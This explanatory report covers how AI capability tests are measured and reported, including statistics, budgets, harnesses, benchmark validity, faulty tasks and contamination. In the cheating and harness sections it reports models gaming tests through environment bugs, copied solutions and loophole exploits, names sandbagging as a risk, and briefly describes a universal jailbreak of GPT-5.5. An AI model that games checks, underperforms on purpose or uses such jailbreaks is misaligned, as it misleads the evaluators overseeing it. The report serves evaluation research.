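NIST's February 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalised accuracy is its expected score on all the similar questions that could have been included.

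A model that always passes 140 of 200 tasks and always fails the other 60 has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 70%, and more runs won't change that. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain by about 6 points either way, because a different 200 tasks might include more or fewer that it fails. If a model instead has a 70% chance of passing each task, ten runs per task give a margin of about 2 points either way for both accuracies, because the choice of tasks no longer matters.

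Testers commonly calculate the standard error of a model's accuracy by dividing the standard deviation of its question scores by √*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, this gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy (accuracy on similar questions) but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

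NIST also recommends a method that is common in other sciences but rare in AI testing, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it describes the chance *p* that a model answers a question correctly as

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*

where *a* is the model's ability and *b* is how easy the question is. The method treats the values of *b* as random draws, usually from a bell curve, and estimates how widely they are spread. This gives the tester an estimate of the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each model. If the assumptions are right, the intervals for generalised accuracy are narrower than those from simple averages. If they are wrong, the intervals may be too narrow, though the tester can check some of the assumptions against the data.

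Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave similar scores to simple averaging but narrower intervals. It also showed that the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the frontier models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for those models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or some of the labels are wrong.

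Testers can also use the method to decide whether to add questions or runs. A group of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about simple tables and the other with arguments to check for logical validity. On the table problems, the models' answers to each question were more consistent, but their success varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic test, and extra questions would help more on the table test.

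For most safety decisions, generalised accuracy is the relevant measure, because malicious users will not limit themselves to the questions in a benchmark. But the intervals for generalised accuracy assume that the tester drew the questions at random from a defined pool, which test builders rarely do. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR believes the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had updated the suite without rigid selection criteria. A standard for test content would therefore have to define the pool of tasks as well as the sample drawn from it.

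### Failures too rare to appear

Some failures matter even if they happen once in thousands of attempts, for example when a safeguard lets through instructions for a weapon. A test may well find no such failures, which limits how high the failure rate can be but doesn't prove that it is zero.

If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

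*p* = 3/*n*

After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure. If one failure occurs in *n* runs, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs about 47,000 runs to support the same claim. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1,000 failures in ten million similar requests.

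The runs also have to be independent. Repeating a prompt adds little information if some prompts almost always get past the safeguard and others almost never do. In that case, running 300 prompts 100 times each gives 30,000 runs but little more evidence than 300 would, and up to 1% of prompts could still get past the safeguard. Grader errors weaken the bound too. If the grader catches only two thirds of failures, the tester needs 45,000 runs without a detected failure to support the same bound.

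The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. This is reasonable for accidental failures if the tester samples from ordinary use, but an attacker looks for inputs that nobody has tested. Thirty thousand failed attempts with known tricks put no statistical limit on how often a new one will succeed, so a tester also needs people or programs that search for weaknesses.

High reliability is equally hard to demonstrate for capabilities. METR estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, the same number that the 3/*n* rule gives for a 1% failure rate. The share of faulty or wrongly graded tasks would also have to be well under 1%. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

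### What a pass mark needs

Suppose a regulator requires extra precautions before the sale of any model that can complete at least 50% of a certain kind of dangerous task. A developer tests its model on 200 such tasks and reports 45%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 52%, so the model's true rate could be 50%. Whether the model should pass depends on whether the regulator would rather risk clearing a dangerous model or holding back a safe one.

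The regulator could simply compare the score with the pass mark. It could require evidence of safety, and clear a model only if the upper bound on its success rate is below 50%. Or it could require evidence of danger, and clear every model unless the lower bound is above 50%. The table shows roughly how often a model would pass under each rule with 200 independent tasks. The bounds are one-sided 95% bounds, which are 1.645 standard errors from the score.

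| Rule for passing | True rate 45% | True rate 50% | True rate 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50% | 91% | 47% | 7% |
| Upper bound below 50% | 42% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Lower bound not above 50% | 99.9% | 95% | 58% |

If the regulator requires evidence of danger to fail a model, more than half of the models with a true rate of 55% will pass. This rule also rewards poor testing, because a developer that uses fewer tasks gets a wider interval and is less likely to fail. Requiring evidence of safety is the better rule for severe dangers, and it gives a developer with a safe model a reason to test it on more tasks.

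It also requires more tasks. With 200 tasks, a score of 45% would fail, since its upper bound is 50.8%. The developer of a model with a true rate of 45% would need about 620 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of passing. If the tasks came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, the developer would need about 2,300.

The rule must also limit the number of attempts. A model with a true rate of 50% has a 5% chance of passing when the regulator requires evidence of safety. If its developer may run the test three times with fresh tasks and submit the best result, the chance rises to 14%.

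### When the tasks run out

Some abilities have far too few test tasks. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR published its warning about horizons above 16 hours with this result.

If a regulator had set a limit of 24 hours, this result would not have been evidence of either safety or danger. More runs would not have helped much, because the uncertainty came mainly from the small number of long tasks. A model that passes three of five tasks could have a true success rate between 23% and 88% on tasks of that kind.

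METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It redraws its task families, tasks and runs at random many times, fits a new curve each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The upper bounds are so high because, when a model fails only a few tasks, the draws sometimes leave out most of the failures, and the fitted curve then places the horizon far beyond the longest tasks.

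In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says she does not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The estimate's interval runs from about the level of Opus 4.5, the previous leader, to 66 hours, far above the 24 hours she had forecast for the best model at the end of 2026.

Adding tasks narrows the intervals. In January, METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But a bootstrap covers only the uncertainty from the selection of tasks and runs. METR wrote in its January limitations note that different conventions for the human times could change a horizon by more than a quarter. For example, METR leaves out people who failed a task, which they often did for irrelevant reasons. Counting their time as evidence that the task takes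 longer would raise the estimates.

METR also has too few tasks to fit more than two or three numbers per model, so it describes each model's curve with one midpoint and one slope. If a new model improves only on the longest tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model is no worse at any task. A rule against releasing models above a certain 80% horizon could then block the weaker model and allow the more capable one.

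Like METR's March correction, these problems matter much more for a decision about one model than for the long-term trend. METR considers it pointless to ask whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Evaluators can get more information from a few tasks by grading them on a scale. One of the five tasks METR used for Claude Opus 5.5 was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The time a model achieves reveals more about its ability than a pass or a fail would. However, the result still covers only one kind of research problem, and METR described the whole evaluation as preliminary.

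## Can a protocol be fixed when the score depends on how hard the tester tries?

Testers should run two models under identical conditions to compare them, but should adapt the prompts, tools and budget to a single model, until its score stops rising, to find out what a skilled user could get out of it. These aims conflict because the same conditions can suit one model much better than another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), a guide from the International Network that ran the three joint exercises, recommends always grading models in the same way. How far testers standardise the prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn.

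For dangerous capabilities, they usually want to learn the most a model can do, so this advice leaves much of the protocol unspecified. Recent experiments show that the unspecified parts can greatly change the result.

### Larger budgets

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute and the security company Irregular ran on their private hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns, about 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. Models solved around 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so each further gain required twice as large an increase in budget as the one before. A single attempt still cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

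UK AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks step by step. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the budget on these ranges from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

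A tight token budget affects long tasks first. UK AISI compared how long each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it, and found that a task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the long tasks that determine a time horizon. On UK AISI's cyber tasks, the leading models' 80% time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

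The effect extends beyond hacking, but its size varies between benchmarks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models with the same harness and far larger budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, which contains expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, though the team used only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark that testers already run with large budgets, raising it from 16 to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, using more than 600 times the usual budget also added only 0.3 points.

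UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, fit this explanation less well, because the models gained about 12 points without any tools. They gained 15.5 points when they received feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they did not, so part of the gain came from being able to guess again.

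A standard can't set a token budget once and keep it, even a generous one. Newer models generally make better use of extra tokens, so a budget that is adequate today will probably understate what later models can do. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found that time horizons on its cyber tasks grew about 60% faster when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

### What the harness lets a model remember

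A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the harness has to drop or shorten part of the record. One method, compaction, replaces the older part with a summary. GPT-5.5 performed better with compaction than without it on OpenAI's own cyber ranges, and OpenAI gives this as an example of a harness changing the measured capability.

The effect is particularly large on ARC-AGI-3, an ARC Prize Foundation benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the model must work out for itself. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. Once the record exceeded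 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's results for two harnesses on non-public games. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's context management, which for Astra means preserved reasoning and compaction.

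| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

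(Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.)

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, so the gap was not caused by ARC Prize spending less on the Standard runs.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It will now publish both results with labels. The labels are necessary because many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made it too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which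 is still a very large improvement.

A gap in scores between harnesses can come mostly from the time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI models on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench with two harnesses, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the neutral Terminus-2. At the default time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex. Most of that gap closed when the limit was extended to as much as 32 times the original, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mainly made the models faster, but a tester who kept the default limit could easily have concluded that it made them more capable.

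### Three kinds of claim

In its playbook, published in May 2026, OpenAI proposes that testers choose the harness according to the claim they want to support.

| Claim | Harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task under strong elicitation | The strongest credible set-up for that model, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use | The set-up, the elicitation guidance, the budget, the tokens, cost and time used, and why the set-up is a fair proxy |
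| One model outperforms another in a controlled comparison | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen beforehand, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared set-up, the cost and token use, and known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand a determined attack | A set-up that produces the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of adversary | The behaviour and safeguards tested, the attack strategy, its harness and its budget |

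Reports should also describe checks for problems such as reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the tester should call it a lower bound.

Under this scheme, both of Astra's results are legitimate. Only the 62.7% supports a comparison between models, but the 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do in a product that manages its memory well.

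For safeguards, OpenAI cites UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, in which the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn. Testing only simple prompts might have missed both the attack and its usefulness over a long session. OpenAI adds that an unrealistically large attack budget can also exaggerate the danger.

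The playbook leaves open how to test for misaligned tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. OpenAI notes that a harness built for long tasks may change which unintended behaviours appear. A tester measuring a capability wants the highest credible score, but a tendency has no equivalent target. Enough pressure may produce behaviour that would never occur in ordinary use, while a very simple harness may give the model no opportunity to misbehave. The harness would have to resemble real use, but people use agents in many ways.

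### Codex as a minimum

OpenAI asks anyone testing the capabilities of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex. This should reduce underestimation, because users and attackers have access to Codex, and the Terminal-Bench results show how much lower a model can score with a plainer harness and an ordinary time limit. Testers can also add a stronger harness of their own. The request does not obviously serve OpenAI's interests, since a higher score in a test of dangerous capabilities is more likely to bring restrictions on the company.

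The playbook mentions the open-source command-line version of Codex as a possible shared harness for coding agents from different companies. But OpenAI observes in its article on ARC-AGI-3 that commercial developers optimise harnesses for the features and quirks of each model. Another company's model might do worse in Codex than in its own harness, and a comparison of products would then partly measure compatibility with OpenAI's software.

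Using Codex, even as a minimum, means that the tested company supplies part of the measuring instrument. OpenAI can update Codex between two tests, and a tester with only ten business days may not have time to go beyond that minimum. Testers also sometimes cannot inspect how a developer's system manages context. In the Provider Adapter harness, for example, ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the system preserves.

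Testing without Codex would probably give a less accurate estimate of what users can do, so these reasons do not justify rejecting the request. But a standard should require the tester to record the exact version, keep it fixed throughout a comparison, and also run a harness that the developer did not write. It would be better to agree on these conditions soon, because OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the company's playbook and testing partnerships as a foundation for practices that others can standardise.

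### A curve instead of a score

UK AISI and McFadyen's team both recommend reporting capability as a curve over budget. This does not require a separate test for every budget. The tester can give each run a large budget and note how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The curve is then

S(*t*) = (runs that succeeded within *t* tokens) / (all runs)

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies the same idea to security agents by imposing smaller budgets on completed runs. Extra budget improved results on Cybench, the set of security puzzles, but did not meaningfully improve them on a defensive task.

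Real performance can fall as the budget grows, but a curve of this kind cannot show it, because an early success counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong answer. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes a task in which agents estimate redshifts, which are used to work out how far away galaxies are. When the agents had little information about the task, a larger budget lowered their average score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach for longer. A standard therefore has to specify which answer counts. The first success is appropriate for an attacker who can see whether an exploit works, but someone who asks for medical advice has no answer key and will probably rely on the last answer.

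The protocol also has to specify how the tester divides the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The ten short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath.

With these rules settled, the tester could draw one curve with a shared harness and another with a harness tailored to the model. The shared curve would allow comparisons between models, and the tailored curve would estimate what a skilled user could achieve. If the curves meet at large budgets, as they nearly did on Terminal-Bench, the tailored harness mainly saves time. If they stay apart, the shared harness is limiting the model in some other way.

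A standard can prescribe how much effort goes into building a tailored harness, such as the same number of staff hours and trial runs for each model, though not the harness itself. The tester should tune the harness on tasks that do not count towards the final score, because repeated adjustments can fit it to the quirks of particular questions. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This split makes the final score less precise. Out of 200 tasks, only 40 to 60 would be left for scoring, and the margin of error on a score of 70% would grow from about 6 points to between 12 and 14.

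The tester also needs a rule for when to stop raising the budget. McFadyen and colleagues describe a curve as having weak remaining growth if its slope at the largest budget, *T*, is below one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. They calculate the slope from the last doubling:

slope = (S(*T*) − S(*T*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as flat if the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. The researchers use this threshold only to describe curves. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, 0.3 points is 1.5 successes out of 500, so two late successes are enough to make the curve count as rising. With 12 tasks, one is enough. A stopping rule based on this threshold would have to account for that uncertainty.

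A model's score can also stay flat before it starts to rise with the budget. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who counted only full completions and raised the budget from 10 to 20 million would have seen no improvement and stopped too early. Counting how many of the 32 steps a model completes makes this mistake less likely. UK AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets", which it intends to find by checking whether a model still reaches harder tasks as its budget grows.

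Sometimes the score may never plateau. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although the gains shrank. Without a plateau, the tester has to set the budget according to the danger in question. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of one success is *c*/*p*. An attack that costs $60 per attempt and works 5% of the time costs an average of $1,200 per success, which a criminal group could easily afford.

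Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success at several budgets. As the budget grows, this cost falls when the model begins to succeed, then rises when most of the extra tokens go into attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker who can try repeatedly. A government that needs a single success might spend far more, so a standard would have to state which attacker's resources the test should represent.

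Testers can save some of the expense of repeated runs by choosing which tasks to repeat. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes that testers stop collecting data on a task once the result is precise enough and move the effort to tasks at the limits of the model's ability.

### Why a negative result stays provisional

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, but failures prove only that it did not succeed with the prompts, harness and budget used in the test. Even 300 failed runs of The Last Ones at 20 million tokens would not have set an upper limit on the completion rate at 30 million, where completions became possible.

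However hard testers try, they cannot prove that a model lacks a capability. After release, many more people can look for better harnesses, and as tokens get cheaper, more of them can afford large budgets. A standard could still require developers to report the conditions behind a negative result, for example that the model did not complete the task with a named harness and up to 100 million tokens. It could also require them to repeat the test when a much better harness appears or tokens become much cheaper.

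A regulator could also leave a safety margin by setting the pass mark below the level it considers dangerous, but it would be hard to decide how far below. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A margin wide enough to cover such a rise would also hold back many models whose scores would never rise that much. A narrower margin would work only if testers had already found most of what the model can do.

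## Do the tasks measure what they claim to measure?

A larger budget or a better harness helps only if success on the tasks depends on the ability the tester cares about. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about that ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, the school mathematics test from the first joint exercise, as an example. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key.

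The links between these three can fail in several ways. A model may have memorised the problems during training. It may reason correctly but be marked wrong because the script fails to find the answer in its text, which is partly why the Singaporean and American scores differed. The choice of problems also matters. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on it may still fail when the numbers are larger.

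METR acknowledges that its time horizon has similar limits. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, while most paid work is messier. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests alone. The human completion times come from people who were new to the project, so an experienced colleague might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

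### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and Kearns's team studied how often benchmark designers deal with such problems. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for those about language-model benchmarks, then narrowed the results, first with GPT-4o mini and then by hand. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the remaining 445 papers, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

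| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability or behaviour it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested. This was a particular problem for alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure qualities such as "harmlessness". Two laboratories could follow the same protocol, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model is harmless.

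The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, they scored 0.52 for agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test may be good even if its paper gives no evidence of validity. The review covers only published academic benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether the private tests that developers use for dangerous capabilities are any better.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

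In τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to look up the rules and refuse, but an agent that does nothing also passes.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this result and proposes a checklist to prevent others like it. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded. The τ-bench tasks lack task validity. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, lacks outcome validity, because its checks accepted so much incorrect code that scores were 31 points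 too high.

The team, which included UK AISI staff, based the checklist on earlier research, its own experience, and 17 benchmarks that leading developers use or that won academic awards. It applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance software work, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. The team also used the checklist while improving CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, and cut the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points.

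Some benchmark designers now voluntarily report how well their benchmarks meet the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does so for a set of research tasks and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap.

A standard could easily require two of these checks. The tester would run an agent that does nothing, which should score close to zero, and a program that submits the known solution, which should score 100%. But they would miss a grader that accepts the known solution but rejects other correct ones.

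### Faulty tasks in trusted tests

SWE-bench Verified had this fault even though experts had checked it. It grades solutions using the tests that each software project's programmers wrote for their own fix of the bug. For the 2024 version, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. AI developers then used it as a standard measure in their launches for 18 months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One task, for example, is to have a program read Python's type hints, but the tests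 require a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those described. The tests for one problem cover three bugs, but its description mentions only one.

The 82 or so faulty problems make up 16% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would have scored at most 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI's selection also meant the audit could find overly strict tests but was unlikely to find lenient ones. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect fixes.

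OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to the new test, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited that benchmark as well and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this audit. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these two figures and leaves out any faults the filter missed.

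*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit of the whole set, reports that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. This figure seems lower than OpenAI's two counts mainly because it excludes tasks with lenient tests. Without those tasks, OpenAI's counts fall to about 23% and 25%.

If that many tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 77%, yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some models must have passed tasks that OpenAI considered broken, either by guessing or by finding out what the tests required. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

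Writing new problems does not prevent errors either. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, but in June 2026 Epoch AI announced that 42% of them contained errors. By then testers had relied on the main set for more than 15 months and on Tier 4, the hardest problems, for almost a year. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a web agency's summary, reports that earlier human checks had found errors in about one problem in 20 and that an AI-assisted audit found the rest. The corrections raised scores but left the models in much the same order, so the errors matter more for a fixed pass mark than for a ranking.

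Faulty tasks also matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible. If a model solves half of the sound tasks, the impossible ones account for about 10% of its failures, but if it solves 95%, they account for about half. A standard should therefore require testers to re-examine the remaining failures as scores rise, however carefully the tasks were checked at the start.

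### How to count cheating

A sound task can still produce a misleading score if the model cheats. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs with cheating.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which understates a model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can pass by any means. This is a poor measure of research skill, but in a security test the ability to break into the grading system may itself be dangerous. Excluding runs with cheating assumes that the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. This assumption may not hold, because *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports evidence that models may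 cheat more severely when they are stuck. When METR excluded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, and the interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

According to an AI-generated news article credited to Smith, GPT-5.4 had a similar gap, with a time horizon of 5.7 hours if cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours if it counted as success. The article is a less reliable source than METR's own reports.

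The tester also has to decide where cheating begins. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, uses a language model to rate each of 1,300 runs for suspicious behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. Honest work scores about 0. A first suspicious step, such as opening a file that contains the solution, scores about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass in the submitted work scores at least 0.85. If an agent opened the solution file but then wrote its own program, the run would count as cheating with a cut-off of 0.2 but not with a cut-off of 0.5.

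A standard must set both the cut-off and the scoring rule before anyone sees the results, so that no developer can choose whichever suits its model. For capability tests, a sensible default would be to count cheating as failure, also publish the result with cheating counted as success, and then close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. The reruns would show whether the model can do the work without cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends reporting whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed, the rule for judging exploits, and whether the model could inspect the tests.

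This checking has to continue with each new model, because training can change how often models cheat. The same survey cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%.

### Answers from memory

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also produced unusually direct evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter in training, from the release notes of a later version of the software.

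OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5 tried different prompts on each model for up to 15 turns on every task. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini could reproduce a task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's identification number.

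The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI gives evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, partly because they knew details that the tests required but the task descriptions left out. Contamination and faulty tasks therefore make each other worse, because a model that has memorised the original fix can pass a task that a better programmer would fail.

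### Hidden tests

Keeping the tasks secret is the obvious protection. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside organisations supply unpublished data, and developers volunteer their models for testing. NIST runs every model on the same data with the same metrics and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), the programme began with three tests and results from one model, and could eventually cover hundreds of tasks.

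The first tests involve quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so they provide little evidence about the dangers that pre-deployment tests usually address. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Secrecy reduces the chance that a model has memorised the answers, but does not make the tasks more representative.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in October 2026, is closer to a test of dangerous capabilities. It has 600 unpublished questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a model. But the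 accuracy figures only measure how well models answer the benchmark's questions, and a novice might ask the wrong questions or misunderstand the answers.

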